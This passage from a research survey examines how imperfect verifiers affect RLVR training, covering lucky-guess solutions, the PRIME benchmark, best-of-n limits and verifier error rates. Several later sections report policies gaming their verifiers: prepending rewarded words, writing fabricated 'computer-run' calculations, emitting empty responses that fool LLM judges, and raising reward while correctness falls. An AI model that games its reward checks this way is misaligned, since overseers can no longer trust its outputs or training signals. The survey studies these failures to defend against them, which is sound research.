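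These percentages also depend on how strict the annotators were. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to very hard physics questions by three leading models. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error, counting any false statement, even one that no later step relied on. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) separates harmless defects from fatal ones. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, a panel of models found an average of 0.99 defects in each right-answer solution by one Nemotron model, of which 0.17 were fatal.

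### What PRIME measures

The problems in PRIME come from a pool of more than seven million from university textbooks and exams. Wang and colleagues removed those without a clear answer, then had three strong models solve the rest and kept a problem only if at least one model's answer matched the textbook's. Several reasoning models then wrote solutions to the remaining problems.

To find solutions that are hard to judge, Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judge each solution eight times, and kept only those that got split verdicts. Eighteen experts then labelled 2,530 of these for whether the final answer was right and whether sound reasoning led to it.

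Every verifier in the test received the problem, the response and the reference answer, but no worked solution. General-purpose models judged the derivation and the answer separately, and accepted a response only if both passed. Specialised answer checkers used their standard procedures. The table shows accuracy on the two labels and, where Wang and colleagues report it, the share of lucky guesses that the verifier rejected.

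| Verifier | Accuracy on final answer | Accuracy on whole solution | Lucky guesses caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Math-Verify | 67.7% | 65.9% | – |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.66% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 88.2% | 74.3% | 9.09% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4% | 75.2% | 22.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0% | 79.7% | 36.83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.92% |
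| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 91.4% | 87.0% | – |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 91.5% | 88.6% | – |

The better verifiers differ little in how accurately they judge final answers. CompassVerifier is within three points of Gemini 2.5 Pro on that measure but 15 points behind when judging the whole solution. It accepts almost every right answer reached by wrong reasoning, as expected of a model trained to compare answers.

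Extended reasoning helps models much more when they check a whole solution than when they only compare answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 77.1% on whole solutions without extended reasoning and 87.0% with it. A model has to work through a derivation to find a flaw in it, but it can often compare two expressions without doing so.

GPT-OSS-120B probably catches more ordinary lucky guesses than its 45.92% score suggests, because the same model was used to choose the samples. The filter removed the lucky guesses it caught in all eight attempts, which lowers its score, and those it missed every time, which raises it. The first effect should be larger for a model that is usually right. The filter disadvantages the other verifiers less, since they make different mistakes.

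The grading prompt is also lenient in one respect. Under it, the grader treats a derivation as correct unless they find a definite error, and treats a response with no working as having a correct derivation, so a model that states only the right answer passes.

### What a filter with this accuracy would do

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 right answers, of which 170 are lucky guesses. A verifier catches 46% of the lucky guesses and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound solutions. (The 10% is an assumption.)

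| | Sound | Lucky guess | Total | Flawed share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before filtering | 830 | 170 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Accepted | 747 | 92 | 839 | 11% |
| Rejected | 83 | 78 | 161 | 48% |

The share of solutions with flawed reasoning falls from 17% to about 11%, but the verifier rejects slightly more sound solutions than flawed ones. That may be acceptable when a system needs only one good solution out of many, but less so when each solution takes a lot of resources to produce.

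Catching more lucky guesses would help more than rejecting fewer sound solutions. The flawed share would fall to about 4% if the verifier caught 80% of the lucky guesses, but it would still be 10% if the verifier caught 46% and never rejected a sound solution.

It is not unusual for automatic step checks to catch fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, they found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in such solutions.

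### Does a reference help to find the flaw?

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether a reference answer makes a model better at checking reasoning. Eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, looked for errors in the 237 physics solutions, first with only the problem and the solution, and then with the correct answer as well. The prompt included a warning that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

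Providing the correct answer raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound ones passed) from 64% to 80%. However, the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that had an error but reached the right answer, the detection rate fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). The reference answer gave no visible help with these solutions, although the sample is too small to rule out a slight benefit.

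Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models false reference answers. When the reference for a flawed solution was that solution's own wrong answer, the share of these solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the level without any reference. When a sound solution was paired with a wrong reference, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the model marked an intermediate step as wrong.

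The models evidently inferred from the answer whether there was an error, and then looked for a step to mark as wrong. This matters because answer keys contain mistakes. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

A full reference solution might work better because it shows the steps. Dekoninck and colleagues had eight models judge 292 olympiad-style proofs as correct or incorrect, with and without the official solution.

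| Judge | Without solution | With solution |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 75.4% |

The weakest judge gained the most and the strongest gained nothing, but none of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5 also had little room to improve, because two human judges agreed on only 90.4% of proofs. The experiment tests the detection of lucky guesses only indirectly, because the proofs were not selected for having right answers. Its results still fit the weak effect of marking schemes on yes-or-no verdicts in the NVIDIA experiments.

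### Checking forwards and backwards with tools

A verifier can also gather its own context. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agentic Verifier, which judges solutions without a reference answer. It checks each solution twice and can run Python code.

The forward check starts from the problem and asks whether each step follows from the ones before it. The backward check starts from the final answer and asks what must be true for it to hold, then whether the solution established that. It is meant to catch solutions that read smoothly but ignore a condition in the problem. Each check has three stages:

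1. The model lists the points to verify, without judging any of them.
2. It works through the list and can run code up to three times.
3. It reviews the results and gives a verdict of true or false.

For best-of-n selection, the system averages the probability of "true" from the two checks and returns the solution with the highest average. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to do both jobs, first on 15,000 examples of successful checks and then with GRPO on 50,000 more.

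The table shows how often several verifiers picked a right answer from 128 solutions by a small Qwen model.

| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (ORM) | 53.8% | 87.6% | 36.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (ORM) | 55.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (PRM) | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, single check | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| Agentic Verifier, Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

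*AgentV-RL* reports in its abstract a gain of 25.2 points over the best ORMs, which is its lead over Skywork's model on MATH500. Its 6.6-point lead over the same Qwen model with a single check is more informative. It beats the best PRM by 8.8 points on MATH500 but trails it on the easier GSM8K problems. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 6.6-point lead there amounts to two problems.

Most of the improvement comes from the structured checking and the training. Without Python, the verifier still reached 77.4% on MATH500. The double check uses about 8,300 tokens per solution, compared with 2,600 for a single check.

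These tests measure whether the chosen answer is right, so they do not show whether the method catches solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Training may even teach the verifier to accept such solutions. The verifier receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the solution's label and −1 if it does not. If the label depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one, as is usual, the verifier receives −1 when it correctly rejects a solution for wrong reasoning that led to the right answer.

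### Lucky guesses in best-of-n selection

Sampling more responses makes it more likely that at least one is sound, but it also gives the verifier more chances to accept a flawed one. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses to a problem are sound, 10% are lucky guesses and 70% are wrong. The verifier rejects every wrong answer but accepts 90% of the sound responses and 54% of the lucky guesses. Each response then has an 18% chance of being sound and accepted, and a 5.4% chance of being a lucky guess and accepted.

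If the system returns the first response that passes, that response's solution will be sound about 77% of the time (18 ÷ 23.4). With ten samples, the system returns a sound solution about 72% of the time, because sometimes none passes, and no number of samples can raise this above 77%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives this kind of ceiling for imperfect verifiers in general. With few samples, an imperfect verifier works almost as well as a perfect one, but with many, its false positives set the limit.

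Asking the verifier several times and taking a majority vote does not necessarily help, because voting strengthens whichever verdict is more common. If the verifier has a 40% chance of catching a certain lucky guess each time, a majority vote over nine independent attempts would catch it only 27% of the time. Repeated attempts by the same model are also rarely independent.

Solutions selected by a reward model can still reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from Llama and Qwen models, used a reward model to select among them, and had people read the selected solutions. The share with a right answer and the share with sound reasoning both rose with more samples, but the gap between them remained. Flawed reasoning was also more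 common among right answers on harder problem sets.

In one example, a model needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It computes the sum as 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still gets the right answer because the whole-number part of both is 3. In another, a model assumes three values of a function without justification and still finds the correct maximum. GPT-4o was poor at detecting such errors. The models tested were all from 2024, and newer verifiers should do better.

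In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n selection as a way to choose training examples. They grouped problems by how many attempts the policy needed before the verifier accepted a response, then had people and two language models re-examine a sample of the accepted responses. The table shows the share that each evaluator judged to be false positives. The paper is concerned with answers that match the reference through flawed logic, so the intended standard is sound reasoning.

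| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The share rises because precision falls on problems that the policy rarely solves. Both models found the same trend as the people, but the DeepSeek model found only about half as many false positives as the people did, and Qwen2.5-72B found about a quarter as many. Studies that rely on language models to count false positives may therefore report far too few.

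Better ways of comparing solutions can still help. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and choose one. People judged 26% of its proofs correct without selection, 36% when it chose by giving each proof a verdict or a score, and 47% when it compared proofs in pairs, as in a tournament. More than half of the proofs chosen this last way were still flawed, possibly because o4-mini was judging its own work. In the same study, three of the four models tested for this were worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models.

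A verifier can also be too strict with long reasoning. Models often try an idea, abandon it when it fails and start again, so a solution can contain wrong steps that its conclusion does not depend on. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in such solutions depend on each other, finds that most wrong steps do not contribute to the final answer. A filter that rejects every solution with a wrong step would discard many sound ones.

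### Training a policy only on sound derivations

Wang and colleagues also tested whether rejecting right answers with wrong derivations improves training. GPT-OSS-120B judged every response during training. In one version, any response with the right answer earned a reward. In the other, a response earned a reward of 1 only if both its answer and its derivation passed, and 0 otherwise. Other methods combine the two checks less strictly, for example by adding step scores to the answer reward. The two versions were otherwise identical. Both trained two untuned Qwen3 models for 300 steps on the science questions in WebInstruct-Verified.

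| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, both | 14B, answer only | 14B, both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 21.04 | 29.64 | 28.85 | 37.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.65 | 22.40 | 21.61 | 30.73 |
| Beyond-AIME | 7.94 | 10.94 | 11.27 | 18.58 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.18 | 45.45 | 45.17 | 50.66 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.91 | 31.00 | 41.26 | 31.60 |
| MATH-500 | 83.20 | 86.40 | 85.00 | 91.20 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.90 | 66.12 | 68.86 | 69.61 |
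| Average | 37.12 | 41.70 | 43.15 | 47.07 |

The policy improved in 13 of the 14 comparisons, which is good evidence that checking the derivation helped. Encouragingly, the verifier was good enough even though it misses more than half of the hard lucky guesses, perhaps because it caught the obvious ones, which PRIME leaves out.

On SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate subjects, the 14B policy's score fell by almost 10 points. Wang and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent and do not explain this exception. The score may be unreliable, since policies trained with other verifiers scored from 28 to 41 on the same test. But if scores on one test can vary that much, some of the gains may also be partly due to chance.

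All seven tests score only the final answer, so the experiment shows that the stricter reward produced more right answers, but not whether the policy's derivations also became sounder.

Checking the derivation also did not make up for using a less capable verifier. The 14B policy averaged 42.14 when Qwen3-8B checked both the answer and the derivation, slightly less than when GPT-OSS-120B checked only the answer.

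### Does a better PRIME score mean better training?

Wang and colleagues argue that PRIME can predict which verifier will train the best policy. They compare five verifiers that check both the reasoning and the final answer in each response.

| Verifier | PRIME accuracy, whole solution | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 34.17 | 40.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 34.40 | 42.20 |
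| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 37.16 | 42.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 41.26 | 44.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 41.70 | 47.07 |

A straight line fits these points well. R², the share of the variation in the policies' scores that the line accounts for, is 0.937 for the 8B policy and 0.920 for the 14B policy. Final-answer accuracy is a much poorer predictor, with an R² of about 0.55 for the 8B policy and 0.44 for the 14B policy. This supports the idea that the ability to judge derivations matters.

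However, five points are very few, and adding a sixth weakens the fit. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with Math-Verify, which scores only 65.9% on PRIME. The 8B and 14B policies trained with it averaged 35.04 and 39.07, and the 8B policy did better than those trained with CompassVerifier or Qwen3-4B. Including Math-Verify lowers R² to about 0.59 for the 8B policies and 0.85 for the 14B ones. PRIME may still be useful for comparing model-based verifiers, but it did not predict how well a simple rule would work.

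### Reasoning that does not produce the answer

A derivation can be free of errors and still have little to do with how the model found its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this during RLVR with two new metrics.

*Causal importance* measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token k and record p_k, the probability that the model assigns to its eventual answer at that point. They then compare p_k with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

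causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are the same. Causal importance is close to 0 if the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 before it writes anything and 0.96 at the end. Causal importance is high if the probability stays near 0.10 until the last few steps.

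*Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning alone points to a particular answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning, then have GPT-4o-mini predict it twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both predictions agree and 0 otherwise. This test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task about rearranging a matrix, the model answered more accurately while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

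On many of these tasks, the model did not need to write out its reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained it again with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both metrics had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned first was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one that answered immediately. It was 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one metric was high. Both metrics rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

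Checking each step would not solve this problem, because a model could learn to settle on an answer first and then write a correct derivation. Training on examples of good reasoning helped more. On eight tasks where both metrics had been near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 explanations, sufficiency reached about 0.65 after RLVR, compared with less than 0.1 without them. Causal importance rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and accuracy also improved.

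Rewarding either metric directly also raised both metrics, without any example explanations and with about the same accuracy as ordinary RLVR. A model could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues deleted these restatements, measured again, and found that sufficiency still improved. But the extra rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks the model could initially hardly solve, because the rewards contain no information about how to solve those tasks.

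## What do a verifier's mistakes do to the model being trained?

A verifier that misjudges one response in ten might slow training slightly or ruin the policy. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. In most of these studies, the verifier judges only whether the final answer is right or the program works, so the false positives here are wrong answers and faulty programs that it accepts.

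### How random errors weaken the reward

Let r* be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The actual verifier has a false positive rate ρ+ and a false negative rate ρ−. Its errors are random if their probability depends only on r*, and not on anything else about the problem or the response. A wrong response then earns a reward with probability ρ+, and a correct one with probability 1 − ρ−. One formula covers both cases:

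expected reward = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × r*

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. Since ρ+ is part of every response's expected reward, the subtraction removes it and leaves

(1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × (r* − the group's mean r*)

Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, which statisticians call Youden's index. J equals the share of correct responses the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong responses it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate.

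Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500 that Cai, Wang and colleagues measured in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The last two columns of the table apply those rates to a group with one correct response out of four, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Verifier | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
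| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | +0.67 | −0.22 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | +0.38 | −0.13 |

Dividing by the standard deviation changes these proportions a little, because the verifier's errors affect the standard deviation too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. For a policy that is right a quarter of the time, the gap is 2.31 with the perfect verifier, 2.15 with the rule-based verifier and 1.01 with the language-model verifier, which keeps 44% of the signal rather than 50%.

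### What J predicts

Rad and colleagues use this result to work out how a policy changes over a long training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives a wrong response to a problem with probability p, and

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is below zero, wrong responses take over. A verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one but should eventually produce an equally good policy. In the paper's terms, random errors change the rate of learning but not the policy's fate.

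To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the test suites. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
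| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction is as predicted in every row, and the drop just below zero is large. Training stopped while the policies were still far apart, so the experiment doesn't show that they would end up equally good.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues' formula can account for this through σ. If a policy is right 13% of the time, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives, so the first verifier gives more than twice the signal. Once the policy is right more than half the time, the second verifier gives more signal. That may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives did more damage to small Qwen models trained on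 the easier GSM8K problems.

### Where experiments depart from the prediction

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also tested whether extra compute makes up for random errors. Sampling more responses per problem helped less and less, and the gap in accuracy remained. Sampling more responses is different from training for more steps, so the long-run prediction could still hold, but a developer with a limited budget may never train long enough to reach that point.

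The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the initial model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward. A smaller J puts that point closer to the initial model, so random errors do lower the final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) used such a penalty and a fixed training length, and Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered its policies' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Part of that loss may have occurred because the setup also omitted GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update.

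Some policies tolerate random errors much better than others. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

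How the errors are spread out also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by three to five. This is probably because scattered errors reach more groups. With eight responses per group, flipping 10% of the rewards independently puts at least one error in 57% of groups.

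The strangest departure is at J = 0. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one serious possibility is that the Qwen model had memorised test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) found that the same Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%.

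This problem affects the whole field, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Some of the apparent tolerance of verifier errors may therefore be specific to Qwen models on familiar tests.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct the reward by subtracting ρ+ and dividing by J. With the language model's rates above, an accepted response gets 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. These rewards average 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The developer has to apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. The correction also magnifies chance variation when J is small.

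*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates one pair of error rates from a small set of labelled responses and uses it for all the training data. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points. But one pair of rates cannot describe a verifier that is reliable on most problems and consistently wrong on others.

Wrong reference answers cause that kind of error. The verifier rejects every correct response to the affected problem and accepts responses that repeat the mistake, so J is negative for that problem even if its average over all problems is high. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced references with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 when they replaced all of them. Correcting the reward did not help,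 even using the true error rates.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A *systematic* error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the verifier's error rates change during training even if the verifier stays the same.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this question by deliberately adding flaws to a perfect verifier. They had models add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can always check the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, then tested them on 500 new problems.

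| Verifier's flaw | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a harmless opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a word linked to a bad habit | 0.6% | 2.0% |

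Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%, so the last flaw left them far worse than they began. The verifier with that flaw had a very low false positive rate at first, so its J started close to 1. A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a much lower J but did far less harm.

When the verifier accepted nearby answers, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, so the groups gave no learning signal and progress stopped. The harmless opening word had a similar effect. The policy put it in front of mostly correct solutions and got full reward whether or not the answer was right.

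The last flaw was worse because the policy learned the kind of response in which the word usually appears, not just the word itself. It wrote out calculations as if a computer had run them, with made-up results. Rewarding the word made this habit more common, and the habit replaced the working method.

Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the responses that contain a pattern. Suppose one of four responses is correct and has a true advantage of +1.73, while the three wrong responses have −0.58 each. A pattern that appears in the correct response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while a pattern that appears only in two wrong responses has −0.58.

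They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase, which changed from run to run. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear because the policy learned to solve the task without them. For example, two phrases had similar conditional advantages of −0.13 and −0.14, but the one that initially appeared in 12.8% of responses brought the true reward down to 0.02, while the one that appeared in 5.9% left it at 0.89. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally caused a plateau, whether common or rare, because the policy learned them together with correct solutions.

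Reducing a verifier's errors can make the trained model worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearby answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it produced a worse policy, probably because it pushed all the answers in one direction.

False negatives were much less dangerous. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the program that identified the language, and both then improved at arithmetic. However, a model can only overcome false negatives if it has another way to earn the reward, so training on a subject is useless if the verifier rejects every answer in it.

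Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps made the plateaus temporary, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded pattern and combined it with correct work.

The pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But these results came from flaws planted in a single arithmetic task, and they depended on the starting policy. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word linked to the bad habit, so that flaw didn't harm it.

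### Judges that accept responses with no content

Language models used as verifiers have similar flaws, though unintentional ones. Some accept responses with no content, and a policy exploited this flaw in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier.

At regular intervals during that run, they sampled responses to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o check them against the references. The verifier's rewards and GPT-4o's stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the verifier's rewards jumped while GPT-4o's fell steeply. The same verifier hurt training more clearly on another dataset, where the policy's best score was 55.5, compared with 58.7 without the fine-tuned verifier.

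Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. Their fine-tuned verifier accepted up to 35% of one kind, and a small mathematics model accepted 78% of another. Larger verifiers accepted fewer deceptive answers on average, but models of the same size could differ. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of all the deceptive answers, while its mathematics version accepted 12.0%.

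The most robust verifiers were the two xVerify models, which give a verdict directly instead of writing out their reasoning first. They accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of deceptive answer. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the larger one, the verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. A verifier that writes out its reasoning first may be easier to mislead because the response can influence that reasoning, which then leads to the verdict. But the verifiers were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show whether this is the cause.

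The original model, before fine-tuning, was one of the verifiers that had given good training results, but it also accepted many of the deceptive answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to find this weakness. If so, a verifier that works in one training run may fail with a more capable policy.

Whether training collapses also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), in which Li, Wu and Liu trained the same policy ten times on MATH with a model as the judge. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Fine-tuning the judge to reject known deceptive inputs prevented these collapses, but a new search still found inputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

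### False positives that do little harm

A verifier can reward many faulty responses without the model learning to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on programming problems with weak tests, which miss some faulty programs, and with a stricter version of those tests. With the weak tests, 8.8% of responses earned a reward they would not have earned under the stricter tests, and nearly half of those responses were faulty. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points.

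Three unrelated models made the same mistakes before any training, and the weak tests rewarded those mistakes. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. A reward curve can therefore overstate what a policy has learned even when the false positives do no visible damage.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when accepted errors do take over. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let a be the share of responses that it accepts, and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is a, but the share of responses that are correct is

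a × (1 − h)

If a rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while h rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward improves by 30 points, but the share of correct responses falls from 35% to 32%. Correctness falls at any moment when

a × (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of change of a)

The left side is the loss from accepted responses becoming less accurate, and the right side is the gain from more responses passing.

Training can reinforce a wrong response that the verifier accepts faster than the correct one, even though both earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues' simplest example shows why. A policy chooses among three responses and learns a separate score for each. Suppose the probability is 0.2 for the correct response, 0.3 for a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and 0.5 for a response that the verifier rejects. Training raises the scores of the two accepted responses in proportion to their current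 probabilities, so the wrong one's score rises 1.5 times as fast as the correct one's.

At first, both accepted responses become more likely because the rejected one loses probability. After more training, the probabilities are about 0.28, 0.60 and 0.12. The rejected response now has little probability left to lose, and the accepted error starts to gain probability from the correct response. The average reward keeps rising even though the probability of the correct response has passed its peak.

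In a real language model, one change to the parameters affects many responses at once. Let G, H and N be the average directions of parameter change that make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. The share of errors among accepted responses grows when

(H − G) · (G − N) + h × |H − G|² > 0

The first term is positive if changes to the policy that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. It can also be negative, and then it protects correctness. The second term is never negative and grows with h, so errors that are already common tend to reinforce themselves. Both terms change as the policy changes, so the condition can hold at one stage of training and fail at another.

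### Why training records cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably find these errors from the training record alone. Suppose two training runs have the same problems, policy, verifier and random choices, but some accepted responses are wrong in only one of them. The verifier gives the same rewards in both runs, so the policy gets the same updates and produces the same responses. The two records therefore contain identical rewards, probabilities and gradients, and no method that uses only the record can tell the runs apart.

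Knowing that the verifier makes errors does not solve the problem, because the record gives no indication of which accepted responses are wrong. So no adjustment based on the record alone, including a penalty for moving too far from the initial model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses.

The result still leaves some hope, because it assumes no outside knowledge of the task. A person who sees an empty response knows that it solves nothing, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to get a second opinion that their verifier could not provide. But a smoother reward curve or more verdicts from the same verifier cannot replace an independent check.

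Moya and colleagues propose *audits*, which check whether some of the accepted responses are correct. Their correction makes the accepted errors found by audits less likely, and removes any part of that change that would alter how fast acceptance is rising. Since accepted responses are either correct or errors, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. The guarantee requires the audits to cover all the errors that the policy makes, or at least to point the correction in the right direction. It also requires the correction to be strong enough to overcome the effect of the reward.

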